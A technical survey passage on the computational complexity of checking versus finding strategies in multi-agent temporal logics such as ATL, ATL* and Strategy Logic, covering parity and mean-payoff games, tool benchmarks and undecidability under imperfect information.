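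Even a single step is then hard to analyze. For any Boolean formula F with variables x₁ to x₂₀ and y₁ to y₂₀, we can build a model in which a separate agent sets each variable to true or false. The system moves from the initial state to a state "yes" if F is true and to a state "no" otherwise. The x-agents can force "yes" if and only if some values of the x-variables make F true for all values of the y-variables. This model has three states and a description hardly longer than F, but its initial state has 2⁴⁰ joint actions, about a trillion.

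Deciding whether a state belongs to Pre(A, Z) in such a model is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time by guessing an answer and checking it with an NP solver. Full ATL model checking is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time by calling a Σ₂ᴾ solver repeatedly. Laroussinie and colleagues also treat an older model, the alternating transition system, in which each agent chooses a set of states and the system moves to the one state that all the sets share.

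| How the model gives its transitions | Is a state in Pre(A, Z)? | ATL model checking |
|---|---|---|
| A table of all joint actions | Well below P | Complete for P |
| Sets of states chosen by the agents | Complete for NP | Complete for Δ₂ᴾ |
| An ordered list of conditions | Complete for Σ₂ᴾ | Complete for Δ₃ᴾ |

With lists of conditions, finding a strategy is harder than checking one, unless complexity classes that most theorists believe are different turn out to be equal. Checking a given memoryless strategy against a simple goal takes one call to an NP solver, which determines whether the other agents can make the strategy fail. The algorithm that Bulling and colleagues describe for finding a strategy makes the same call, but first guesses the strategy.

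### What a negative answer proves

Suppose the loop for "reach p" ends and the initial state is not in W. At any state outside W, whatever joint action the coalition chooses, the other agents can respond so that the next state is also outside W. Otherwise, the loop would have added the current state to W. So whatever strategy the coalition follows, its outcome set contains a path that stays outside W forever and never reaches p. This holds whether or not the strategy uses memory, so a "no" answer rules out all perfect-recall strategies, and memory does not help the coalition achieve these goals.

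When a coalition has no winning strategy in a turn-based game, the other agents have a strategy to stop it. This is not true of games in general, as the carriage example showed. From a state outside W, every move the coalition can make leads to another state outside W, and on the opponents' turn at least one move does too, so the opponents can keep choosing such moves. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls a set of states like this closed for the coalition, meaning that the opponents can keep the coalition inside it. Turn-based reachability games are therefore determined, which means that one side or the other always has a winning strategy.

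When agents move at once, the argument fails because the opponents' right response may depend on an action they have not seen. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate this with a snowball game. In each round, player 1 throws at the left or the right window while player 2 stands behind one of them. If the windows match, player 2 is hit and the game ends. Otherwise they play another round. No deterministic strategy guarantees player 1 a hit or player 2 safety. For any strategy player 1 fixes, some sequence of positions avoids every throw, and for any strategy player 2 fixes, some sequence of throws hits.

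Player 2 does have a safe response to each throw, which Laroussinie and colleagues call a co-strategy. It is a proper strategy in the turn-based game that Alur and colleagues construct, where the coalition moves first, but player 2 cannot carry it out in the original game. Jamroga overlooks this distinction when he writes that if a coalition cannot enforce a goal, the remaining agents have a strategy to prevent it, which is false for simultaneous moves. Laroussinie and colleagues trace an error in an earlier complexity result for implicit models to the same assumption.

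To find out whether the opponents have a counterstrategy, a user can run the algorithm again with the roles reversed. If A cannot enforce "reach p", the second run checks whether B can enforce "always not p". When the transitions are listed, this run also takes linear time. In the snowball game, the second run also finds no winning strategy, so neither side has a deterministic one.

Sometimes the action tables alone are enough to show that one side has a deterministic winning strategy. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, consider games between two sides and look at the table of next states in each state of the game. They call a table determined if, however we divide its entries into wins and losses for the player who chooses the row, there is either a row of only wins or a column of only losses. If every table in a game is determined,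 then for any goal in a very wide class, one side has a deterministic winning strategy. Conversely, from any table that is not determined, they can build a game in which neither side has such a strategy.

Turn-based games pass this test, and so do some games in which agents choose simultaneously. The following table, with next states a, b and c, is one of the paper's examples.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
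|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a | a | c |
| Row 2 | a | b | b |
| Row 3 | c | b | c |

For each pair of the three states, one row and one column contain only that pair. If two of the states are wins for the row player, the row player can choose the row that contains only those two. If just one is a win, the column player can choose the column that contains only the other two.

The carriage example fails the test because, in q0, the table for the earlier goal that the carriage be at position 0 after the next step has neither a row of wins nor a column of losses. One side may still be able to guarantee a win for particular goals, as robot 2's counterstrategy to F pos1 shows.

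A negative answer also rules out only deterministic strategies. If player 1 in the snowball game tosses a coin before each throw, the chance of a hit is one half in every round, whatever player 2 does, so the probability of an eventual hit is 1. De Alfaro and colleagues call such a win "almost-sure" rather than "sure". In another of their games, a player hiding behind a hill wants to run home while the opponent holds a single snowball. If the player runs with a small probability ε in each round, the probability of getting home is at least 1 − ε, but no strategy makes it exactly 1. They call this "limit-sure". The loop for "reach p" finds only the states with a sure win. De Alfaro and colleagues give separate quadratic-time algorithms for almost-sure and limit-sure wins.

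## Richer goals: the gap between knowing who wins and having the strategy

For goals such as "reach p" and "always p", finding a strategy takes about as long as checking one. When the goal may combine temporal operators freely, finding a strategy is harder than checking one. A program can check a finite-memory strategy against any goal in linear temporal logic (LTL) in polynomial space. Deciding whether a coalition has a strategy for such a goal is the model-checking problem for ATL*, which Alur and colleagues prove complete for 2EXPTIME. This gap is proven, while the gap between P and NP is only suspected, because every problem in PSPACE has a singly exponential algorithm and some problems in 2EXPTIME have none.

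### From a formula to a game

The goal F(pos1 ∧ G ¬pos2), for example, requires the carriage to be at position 1 at some point and never at position 2 after that. If the carriage is now at position 0, we can't tell from its position alone whether it is making progress toward the goal, because that depends on where it has been.

The standard method supplies the missing information with an automaton that reads the path one state at a time:

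1. Translate the goal into a deterministic parity automaton. "Deterministic" means that each state of the path leads to exactly one next automaton state. Every automaton state has a number, its priority, and the automaton accepts a path if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.
2. Combine the automaton with the model and turn the result into a turn-based game in which the coalition moves first, as in the previous section.
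3. Solve the resulting parity game, in which the coalition wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

For the carriage, the automaton only has to record whether the carriage has been at position 1 since it was last at position 2. The answer "no" has priority 1 and "yes" has priority 2. A path meets the goal exactly when the answer is "yes" from some point on. If robot 1 is the coalition, the game looks like this.

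| Carriage, answer | Priority | Possible next states if robot 1 waits | Possible next states if robot 1 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0, no | 1 | (q0, no), (q2, no) | (q0, no), (q1, yes) |
| q0, yes | 2 | (q0, yes), (q2, no) | (q0, yes), (q1, yes) |
| q1, yes | 2 | (q0, yes), (q1, yes) | (q1, yes), (q2, no) |
| q2, no | 1 | (q1, yes), (q2, no) | (q0, no), (q2, no) |

Robot 1 wins from both "yes" states by pushing in q0 and waiting in q1, since the carriage then never reaches q2. From a "no" state, robot 2 can copy robot 1's action at every step, so the carriage never moves and the answer stays "no". Robot 1 therefore cannot enforce the goal if the carriage starts in q0, but it can if the carriage has just come to q0 from q1.

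The winner of a parity game always has a memoryless winning strategy. In the original model this becomes a finite-memory strategy whose memory states are the automaton states. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives an example in which the coalition needs memory. Two warehouse robots must keep serving two loading bays, and they can only move a pallet if both choose the same bay. If their strategy is memoryless, the other traffic in the warehouse can always ensure that one bay gets no service after some point. One bit of memory, recording which bay the robots served last, is enough to prevent this.

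### Where the two exponentials come from

*Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications* (Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano, 2015) gives complexity bounds for each step. For a goal φ, the procedure first builds a nondeterministic automaton (one that may have several possible next states) with up to 2^O(|φ|) states. Making the automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially, to 2^(2^O(|φ|)) states with 2^O(|φ|) priorities. The size of the game is the number of these states multiplied by the size of the model, |M|. The time needed to solve the game has an exponent that grows with the number of priorities, so the total time is |M|^(2^O(|φ|)).

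Checking a given strategy requires only the nondeterministic automaton. The checker searches for one bad path, and on a single path the automaton can safely guess what will happen later. In a game, the coalition would have to make these guesses while its opponents can still react to them.

Suppose the opponents can press a button once, whenever they like, and the goal is that from some point on nobody presses it. A nondeterministic automaton for this goal guesses when there will be no more presses. If we put this automaton into the game, the opponents can wait until the coalition has committed to a guess and then press the button, so the coalition loses even though every path meets the goal.

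A deterministic automaton avoids the guess by tracking all the states the nondeterministic one could be in. An automaton with 1,024 states has 2^1,024 sets of states, a number with 309 digits.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Alur and colleagues prove this by a reduction from LTL realizability, the problem of deciding whether some program can satisfy an LTL formula about its inputs and outputs for every sequence of inputs. This problem was already known to be 2EXPTIME-hard, even with a fixed number of signals. They build a model in which every input and output is possible at every step and ask whether the player who controls the outputs can enforce the formula. The size of this model is fixed, so all the difficulty comes from the formula. For a fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model.

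The complexity also falls if we allow only memoryless strategies. ATL* model checking is then PSPACE-complete, as Najib's results confirm. A memoryless strategy is small enough to guess and then check, so finding one is in the same complexity class as checking one. However, the warehouse robots no longer have a strategy under this restriction.

Some restricted goals are easier to check, even with unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues consider plain ATL goals and assume that agents act fairly. Under weak fairness, an agent may not forever ignore an action that stays available, and model checking takes polynomial time. Strong fairness extends this rule to actions that are available infinitely often, even if not continuously, and model checking becomes PSPACE-complete.

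Streett goals are the lists of "if this happens infinitely often, then so does that" requirements from the section on checking. For these goals, finding the winner long took less computation than finding a strategy. The opponent needs no memory, so the usual algorithm solved the game from the opponent's side, which determines the winner but gives the Streett player no strategy. To get one, programs first enlarged the game by a factor of up to k!, where k is the number of requirements, and then solved the larger game. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) removes most of the extra computation by replacing the factor that depended on the enlarged game with the corresponding factor for the original game.

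### One-goal Strategy Logic

In ATL*, a formula can state that a coalition has a strategy but cannot refer to that strategy again. Strategy Logic gives strategies names. ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x", x means "for every strategy x", and (a, x) assigns x to agent a. Čermák and colleagues work with its one-goal fragment, SL[1G], where each goal has a single list of quantifiers and a single assignment of strategies to agents. Their example is rock-paper-scissors:

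x⟨⟨y⟩⟩(1, x)(2, y) G(¬p1 ∧ ¬p2)

Here p1 means that player 1 has won, and p2 means that player 2 has won. The formula is true because, for every strategy of player 1, player 2 has one that makes the same choice each time.

To check such a formula, the program builds a parity game in which the players choose actions one after another, in the order of the quantifiers. The automaton for the goal moves one step after every action has been chosen. The program can extract the strategies from the winning strategy of this game. The worst-case complexity is the same as for model checking ATL*, a logic that SL[1G] includes, so by this measure returning a strategy is no harder than deciding whether one exists.

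This works because strategies in SL[1G] are "behavioral", meaning that an agent's choice after a given history depends only on that history and on what the other agents do at that point. In full Strategy Logic, the choice may also depend on what they would do later or in a play that never takes place. Suppose player 2 must go left exactly when player 1 would press a button if player 2 went right. For every strategy of player 1, player 2 has a suitable strategy, but could choose it only by knowing player 1's plan for a situation that may never arise. The formula for this requirement compares two plays, which SL[1G] does not allow. Model checking for full Strategy Logic is also nonelementary, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds its running time.

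Even a strategy from SL[1G] may be impossible to carry out. Like the co-strategies in the snowball game, player 2's strategy in rock-paper-scissors takes player 1's current choice as an input, but player 2 cannot see that choice in time. A strategy whose quantifier comes first in the formula does not have this problem.

### Two tools and their running times

Čermák and colleagues built the tool MCMAS-SL[1G] and used it to synthesise a scheduler for processes that compete for a resource. The goal is that no process waits forever, whatever the processes do. With six processes the model has only 257 reachable states, but the tool took almost 24 hours. Solving the game took nearly 22 of those hours, while building the automata took less than a hundredth of a second. This version keeps the automata small by translating the requirement for each process into a separate automaton. An earlier version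 that used one automaton for the whole goal ran out of memory.

ATL*AS, the tool of Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, follows the three steps for the carriage. It stores sets of states and transitions as binary decision diagrams, which represent a set as a graph of yes-no questions and are often far smaller than a list of its members. Its algorithm returns the states from which the coalition wins, but no strategy.

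The tool also handles finite runs, which end when the system reaches a final state. An ordinary finite automaton can then track the goal, and the coalition only has to prevent a run from ending before the goal is met. That condition is an "always" goal, so the loop from the previous section solves the game. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but in the experiments solving the game was often several orders of magnitude faster on finite runs.

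Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tested the finite-run version on a system of agents that share a counter. A program that listed all the states took over 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the version with decision diagrams handled more than 3 million in under an hour and a half. In another test, they kept the model at about 1,000 states and made the formula longer. The time grew slowly up to 11 nested conditions and exponentially from 12. With 19, every program they used to build the automaton ran out of resources.

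For infinite runs, they compared ATL*AS with MCMAS-SL[1G] on the scheduler problem.

| Processes | Time for MCMAS-SL[1G] | Time for ATL*AS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | 3.9 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 | 72 minutes | 6.9 seconds |
| 6 | 16.9 hours | 21 seconds |

They attribute the difference to smaller automata, a faster algorithm for parity games and a simpler logic. But the formulas may differ too. The ATL* formula they print means that each process by itself has a strategy to stop waiting, while the original benchmark requires one scheduler strategy that works for all the processes. The printed formula splits into several short goals, which are much easier to solve. For four or more processes, their times for MCMAS-SL[1G] are consistently about 70 percent of those that Čermák and colleagues published for the original formula. This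 suggests that the older tool was still solving the harder problem, in which case the table overstates the speedup.

### Checking and finding strategies for long-run averages

Some goals concern quantities, such as energy use or throughput. In Najib's warehouse, each delivery earns 4 points for the bay it serves, and each detour takes 1 point from each bay. By alternating between the bays, the robots can guarantee each bay an average of 1/3 of a point per step, which is the most they can guarantee to both. Najib's logic can express that a single strategy achieves both a temporal goal and such an average. Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete when there is one quantity to average, as it is for ATL*.

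The basic form of this problem is the mean-payoff game. Two players move a token along the edges of a finite graph, and the player who owns the current vertex chooses the next edge. Every edge has a weight. The minimizer wants a low long-run average weight, and the maximizer wants a high one. Each vertex has a value, the average that both players can guarantee from there, and both players have memoryless strategies that are optimal from every vertex.

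A program can check in polynomial time whether a pair of memoryless strategies is optimal. From each vertex, the two strategies lead into a cycle, and the outcome is the average weight of that cycle. The program fixes one player's strategy and computes the other's best response by finding the cycle with the highest or lowest average, then does the same with the roles reversed. Both strategies are optimal exactly if neither player can improve the outcome from any vertex.

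In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) compare four problems to study how much it helps to know part of the solution in advance.

| Problem | Known in advance | To find |
|---|---|---|
| Solve | Only the game | All values and an optimal strategy for each player |
| Recover | All values | An optimal strategy for each player |
| ZeroRecover | That all values are 0 | An optimal strategy for each player |
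| FindOther | One player's optimal strategy | An optimal strategy for the other player |

They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would give polynomial-time algorithms for the other three. So, up to polynomial factors, knowing the values does not make it easier to find the strategies.

The rocket example shows why values can help so little. Agents x and z could win from every state, so only the round numbers showed which actions made progress. In mean-payoff games, numbers called biases play a similar role. They measure differences between vertices that don't appear in the long-run average, and a program given the values and suitable biases can easily derive optimal strategies.

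### Solving a game with a solver for a special case

The hardest part of the proof is to solve an arbitrary game G with a program that only works when all values are 0. Dorfman and Zwick first construct such a game without knowing any of the values of G:

1. Put a new vertex in the middle of every edge and let the maximizer jump from there to any original vertex at a very high price. One jump does not affect the long-run average, but jumping again and again is ruinous. The maximizer will jump at most once, to a vertex with the highest value μ, so every vertex now has value μ.
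2. Make a copy in which the players swap roles and all costs change sign. Every vertex in the copy has value −μ.
3. Let the players make moves in the two games alternately. The value is the average of μ and −μ, which is 0.

The solver now returns optimal strategies for the combined game, but these do not directly give strategies for G, because a player's move in one half may depend on the position in the other half. At a vertex with several outgoing edges, Dorfman and Zwick therefore keep one edge, delete the others and run the solver on the combined game again. If all values are still 0, that edge belongs to an optimal strategy.

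If the deletion has changed the values, the solver may return nonsense or run forever. The algorithm therefore runs the solver for all the edges of the vertex in parallel and checks each pair of strategies returned. At least one of these runs must produce a pair that passes. Because the algorithm can check strategies quickly, it can safely use a solver that is sometimes wrong.

This procedure finds some of the vertices in G that have the highest value. Dorfman and Zwick remove these vertices, along with any from which the maximizer can force play to reach them, and repeat the process on the rest.

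### Why a best response is not enough

Once the minimizer's optimal strategy is fixed, only the maximizer still has choices to make, and a program can compute a best response in polynomial time. This does not make FindOther easy, because a best response to an optimal strategy need not be optimal.

Dorfman and Zwick show this with a game on two vertices. The minimizer owns a, the maximizer owns b, and each player can stay or move to the other vertex. Staying costs 0, and going from a to b and back has a negative average cost. Both vertices have value 0.

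Suppose the minimizer stays at a, which is optimal. If the game starts at b, the maximizer gets 0 whether it stays there or moves to a, so moving is a best response. But moving from a to b is also optimal for the minimizer. Against that strategy, moving from b to a produces the cycle with the negative average, so only staying at b guarantees the maximizer 0.

The general proof starts with a game in which all values are 0 and adds an exit, a vertex with a free loop that the minimizer can enter from any of its own vertices. "Always take the exit" is then an optimal strategy for the minimizer. This strategy contains no information about the original game, but any optimal strategy for the maximizer in the extended game is also optimal in the original. A solver for FindOther that is given the exit strategy would therefore have to find the maximizer's strategy without any help from it.

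An anonymous reviewer pointed out a fifth equivalent problem, computing only the values. A program that can do this for every game can also find strategies, by deleting edges one at a time and recomputing the values. The same method could produce a strategy from a tool like ATL*AS that returns only the winning states, if it were applied to the parity game inside the tool, but it would require many runs instead of one.

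### How fast algorithms can solve these games

Parity games are a special case of mean-payoff games. Let n be the number of vertices and d the highest priority, and give each vertex with priority p the reward (−1)ᵖ·nᵈ⁻ᵖ. On any cycle without repeated vertices, the rewards for the lowest priority outweigh all the others combined, so the average is positive exactly when that priority is even.

*Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* (Calude et al., 2017) gave the first quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games, meaning that the exponent in its running time grows only logarithmically. This approach had not worked for mean-payoff games until October 2026, when OpenAI released a quasipolynomial algorithm for them. At about the same time, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave such a bound by a more general method that also covers games with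 random moves.

In late November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) proved that these games can be solved in polynomial time if the number of vertices with random moves is fixed. Ordinary mean-payoff games have no such vertices, so this settles their complexity and that of parity games. The algorithm first solves a game in which later payoffs count for less. It keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. The true value lies between the two guarantees, and each round at least halves the largest gap between them. With a suitable discount, the final strategies are also optimal for the long-run average. Finally, the algorithm uses these strategies to compute the values of the original game.

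Van der Heijden had announced a polynomial algorithm for parity games a year earlier, in *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025), that runs in O(n²(n + m)) time for m edges. But in October 2026, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still called the existence of a polynomial algorithm a longstanding open problem. The polynomial bound therefore depends on the work of Lu and colleagues.

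All four of Dorfman and Zwick's problems now have polynomial-time algorithms, so their theorem is no longer evidence that recovering strategies is hard. It still shows that having a list of values doesn't make the strategies easier to find. The doubly exponential lower bound for ATL* also remains, because the size of the parity game can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Strategy iteration solves these games by repeatedly improving a strategy until no improvement is left. It can take exponential time in the worst case but is usually fast in practice. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps explain why by proving that a variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the payoffs. The slow cases therefore depend on exact payoff values.

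## Why partial information makes strategies hard to find

The loops for "reach p" and "always p" choose an action for each state separately. This works when agents see the whole state, because the choice in one state then never restricts the choice in another. If an agent cannot tell some states apart, its choices in those states are no longer independent.

### One action for several states

If robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, it cannot tell q0 from q2, and so it cannot keep the carriage away from position 1 when starting from q0. The loop for "always p" gives the wrong answer here. It starts with {q0, q2} and stops there, because waiting works in q0 and pushing works in q2. But robot 1 must either wait in both states or push in both, and both strategies fail.

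An obvious repair is to treat states that look alike as a group and look for one action that works in all of them. This gives the right answer for robot 1, but it is too strict for coalitions. Suppose the two robots want the carriage to be at position 0 after the next step, wherever it is now. No single joint action achieves this, because each one either leaves the carriage in place or moves it in the same direction from all three positions. But robot 2 sees the texture of the floor, which differs between q0 and q2, so the robots have a uniform strategy after all:

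| Carriage now at | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | pushes | pushes | q0 |
| q1 | waits | pushes | q0 |
| q2 | pushes | waits | q0 |

Robot 1 takes the same action in q0 and q2, and robot 2 takes the same action in q0 and q1. Bulling and colleagues overlooked strategies of this kind. Their algorithm for one-step goals looked for a single joint action, and they concluded that partial information does not make such goals harder. According to an erratum, however, the problem is NP-hard for coalitions of more than two agents. Bulling and colleagues also write that no memoryless strategy can bring the carriage to a given position and keep it there, but the strategy in the table does this for position 0.

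Strategies are hard to find because the groups overlap. Changing robot 1's action in q0 also changes it in q2, where robot 2 may then need a different action. In a larger model, that change could affect further states. A program that works backwards from the goal cannot finalize the actions one state at a time, because a later choice may undo an earlier one.

### Objective and subjective ability

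Partial information also makes it less clear what it means to have a strategy. Take the robber who cannot see the vault's one-digit code, and suppose that the code is 0 and the robber has only one attempt. "Enter 0" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the vault. Whether the robber is able to open the vault depends on which of two definitions we use:

- Coalition A has the objective ability to achieve φ in state q if it has a uniform strategy σ such that φ holds on every path in out(q, σ).
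- A has the subjective ability if it has a uniform strategy σ such that φ holds on every path in out(q′, σ), for every state q′ that looks like q to at least one member of A.

The robber has objective but not subjective ability, because "enter 0" fails if the code is 1, and the robber cannot rule that out.

The words "at least one member" make the subjective condition demanding for a coalition. If the carriage is in q0 and both robots always wait, the carriage never reaches position 1, so the robots have the objective ability to avoid position 1. They lack the subjective ability because, as far as robot 2 can see, the carriage might already be there. Robot 1 can tell q0 from q1 and could rule this out, but the definition does not let the robots share what they see.

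Under the subjective definition, ATL can also express knowledge. The goal p U p holds on a path exactly when p is true in its first state, so the strategy is irrelevant. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(p U p) therefore means that p is true in every state that agent a considers possible, which is to say that a knows p.

Pilecki and colleagues point out that the objective definition can simulate the subjective one if we add a first transition that the environment controls. In the vault example, we can start the model before the guard sets the code. The robber then has no objective ability either, since one strategy has to work for both codes.

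The backward loop fails under both definitions. Under the objective definition, it can add too many states. Once the guard has set the code, the robber can open the vault whichever code was chosen, so the loop would also add the state before the guard's choice, where no uniform strategy works.

Under the subjective definition, the loop can miss states where a strategy works. Suppose the robber finds a note with the code at home and then goes to the vault, where the two possible codes, 0 and 1, look the same. If the code is 0, the memoryless strategy "go to the vault and enter 0" works from home. At the vault, however, the robber no longer has the subjective ability, because the robber's strategy is memoryless and the code might be 1. The loop works backwards from the open vault, so it stops before reaching the robber's home.

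### Guess and check

For memoryless strategies, there is a simple procedure that always gives the right answer. To find out whether coalition A can enforce φ from state q, a nondeterministic machine can

1. guess a uniform strategy σ for A;
2. trim the model with σ and check whether φ holds on all paths from q.

The second step is the check of a given strategy, which takes linear time for plain ATL goals. The guess is short too, since it consists of one action for each agent and each group of states that look alike to that agent. The problem is therefore in NP. (For subjective ability, the machine checks the same strategy from every state the coalition considers possible.)

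The problem is also NP-hard, because a uniform strategy can represent an assignment of truth values to variables. Take a Boolean formula that consists of several clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. We can turn the formula into a game:

1. The opponent picks a clause.
2. The player picks a literal from that clause.
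3. The player sets the literal's variable to true or false, and wins if this makes the literal true.

All states in which the player sets the variable x look the same to the player, so a uniform memoryless strategy gives x the same value every time. The player therefore has a winning strategy exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. With full information, the player could win even for the contradictory formula "x and not x", by setting x to true for the first clause and to false for the second. A player with memory could do the same by remembering which clause the opponent picked.

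With partial information, deciding whether the coalition has a winning strategy is NP-complete for a formula with one coalition operator and no negation in front of it, as Pilecki and colleagues note. With full information, it takes linear time. Negative answers are also harder to justify. With full information, a program can use the final set W to verify quickly that the coalition fails from every state outside it. With partial information, there is no short proof of failure in general unless NP is closed under complement, which most theorists doubt.

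Full ATL allows nested coalition operators. For example, the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩F p means that agent 1 can bring about a state in which agent 2 cannot enforce reaching p. To evaluate it, a program first uses an NP solver to check, for each state, whether agent 2 can enforce reaching p from there. It marks the states where agent 2 cannot, then calls the solver again to check whether agent 1 can reach a marked state. Later calls depend on earlier results, but the number of calls is at most the number of states times the number of operators, so the problem is in Δ₂ᴾ.

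Model checking ATL with uniform memoryless strategies is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Bulling and colleagues sketch the proof, which starts from a chain of satisfiability problems in which later formulas can refer to the answers for earlier ones. Model checking ATL* with memoryless strategies is PSPACE-complete under both partial and full information.

### Memory for one agent

Memory can help an agent achieve a plain ATL goal when the agent has partial information, but not when it has full information. If the robber at the vault remembers the note, the two codes lead to different histories, so the robber can enter the right code.

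For a single agent, a program can still decide whether a perfect-recall strategy exists by tracking the set of states the agent considers possible. Robot 1 starts with the set {q0} and has to wait. The set is then {q0, q2}, and neither action is safe in both states.

The agent always knows which set it is in, so this new game has full information and the backward loops work again. But a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) cites a result by Reif that deciding whether one agent can reach a target against one opponent is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. The same method works for a coalition whose members all see the same things.

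### Why memory makes the problem undecidable for coalitions

If the members of a coalition see different things, tracking a single set of possible states is not enough to find a strategy. Robot 1's best action may depend on what robot 2 will do, which depends on what robot 2 has seen and on what it expects robot 1 to do. In general, no finite amount of information is enough to keep track of these dependencies.

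Alur and colleagues had announced that model checking ATL is undecidable for agents with partial information and perfect recall, but they relied on an unpublished communication. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Țiplea, 2011) gave a formal proof. The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. Dima and Țiplea turn each machine into a finite model with three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 can keep the proposition "ok" true forever if and only if the machine never halts.

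The model is finite, so it cannot store the tape. Instead, the tape is spread across the different paths that the game can take. At the start, the game alternates between two special states, and agent 3 decides when this phase ends. The moment at which it ends determines whether the path represents a tape cell or a separator between two cells. Agent 1 notices only visits to the first special state, and agent 2 only visits to the second. As a result, each agent confuses different neighbours:

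| Path | Looks the same to agent 1 as | Looks the same to agent 2 as |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | The separator after cell 5 | The separator before cell 5 |
| The separator after cell 5 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |

Suppose the machine is reading cell 5 and its next step is to move right. The agents have to simulate this step as follows:

1. On the path for cell 5, agent 1 must announce the machine's move. Any other action leads to an error state, where "ok" is false.
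2. Agent 1 cannot tell this path from the one for the separator after cell 5, so it makes the same announcement there. The separator's state records the move.
3. On the separator's path, agent 2 must now repeat the announcement to avoid the error state.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell this path from the one for cell 6, so it makes the announcement there too. The state on that path now records that the machine is reading cell 6.

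The uniformity condition carries information from one path to another, although only one path occurs. When the machine moves left, the agents swap roles. If the machine halts, no correct announcement exists and the coalition cannot avoid the error state. If it never halts, the agents can keep going forever by simulating the machine themselves. Each action is easy to compute, and Dima and Țiplea attribute the undecidability to what the agents can and cannot observe.

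A program can still check any given finite-memory strategy by building its product with the model, so it could search for a winning one by checking each in order of size. But this search cannot succeed in every game the coalition can win. If it did, it would recognise every machine that never halts. Running the machines recognises those that do halt, so the two procedures together would solve the halting problem. The coalition can therefore win some of these games only with an infinite-memory strategy.

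### Restrictions that restore decidability

The proof depends on two agents who each see something the other does not. Information is hierarchical when we can rank the agents so that each one sees at least as much as those below it. If agent 2 ranked above agent 1, it could tell the separator from cell 6, because agent 1 can. The carriage robots do not form a hierarchy, since one sees only colour and the other only texture. They would if robot 1 also had a texture sensor.

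Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in "Decidability results for ATL*, with imperfect information and perfect recall", prove that ATL* model checking is decidable for hierarchical information. More generally, they show that it is decidable for any class of models that meets two conditions. First, given any goal an automaton can express, a program can decide whether a coalition has a strategy for it. Second, changing a model's initial state to another reachable state keeps the model in the class. Together, these conditions let a program evaluate nested operators from the inside out. The result covers models in which the hierarchy changes over time or temporarily disappears.

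Berthon and colleagues (2020) extend the approach to Strategy Logic, for formulas in which inner strategies observe at least as much as outer ones. Model checking these formulas is decidable, but the running time can be a tower of k + 1 exponentials, where k depends on how the formula nests its quantifiers.

Another remedy is to make all actions public. If each robot could see whether the other pushes, robot 1 could track every move from q0 and always know where the carriage is. It could then wait in q0 and push in q2, as it does with full information. Agents may still have private information from the start, but they all see every later action. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues prove in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* that verification is 2EXPTIME-complete in this case, even if the formulas also refer to what agents know. This is the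 same class as for ATL* with full information and perfect recall.

Model checking can remain decidable for part of ATL even when agents share data privately, as in the class of models that Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues define in *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*.

### When the model is a short description

So far, the input has been a list of states and transitions, but a succinct description with 100 Boolean variables can represent 2¹⁰⁰ states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, October 2026) shows that model checking ATL on such descriptions is P^NEXP-complete when agents use uniform memoryless strategies. P^NEXP is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time if it can query a NEXP solver.

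| Logic | Listed states, objective | Listed states, subjective | Succinct description, objective | Succinct description, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL* | PSPACE | PSPACE | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| One-step goals only | P | NP-hard, in Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE | P^NEXP |

The procedure is still guess and check, but the strategies can now be exponentially large. If an agent sees 100 Boolean variables and has to answer "true" or "false", a uniform memoryless strategy is a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows. The hardness proof uses such strategies to represent unknown Boolean functions. It also makes the coalition state the answers to a series of earlier questions. An opponent can challenge an answer, and nested ATL operators then test whether it was right.

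For one-step goals, the two definitions of ability require very different amounts of computation. Under the objective definition, only the coalition's actions in the actual state matter, while the subjective definition requires one strategy to work in every state the coalition considers possible, and there can be exponentially many of these states.

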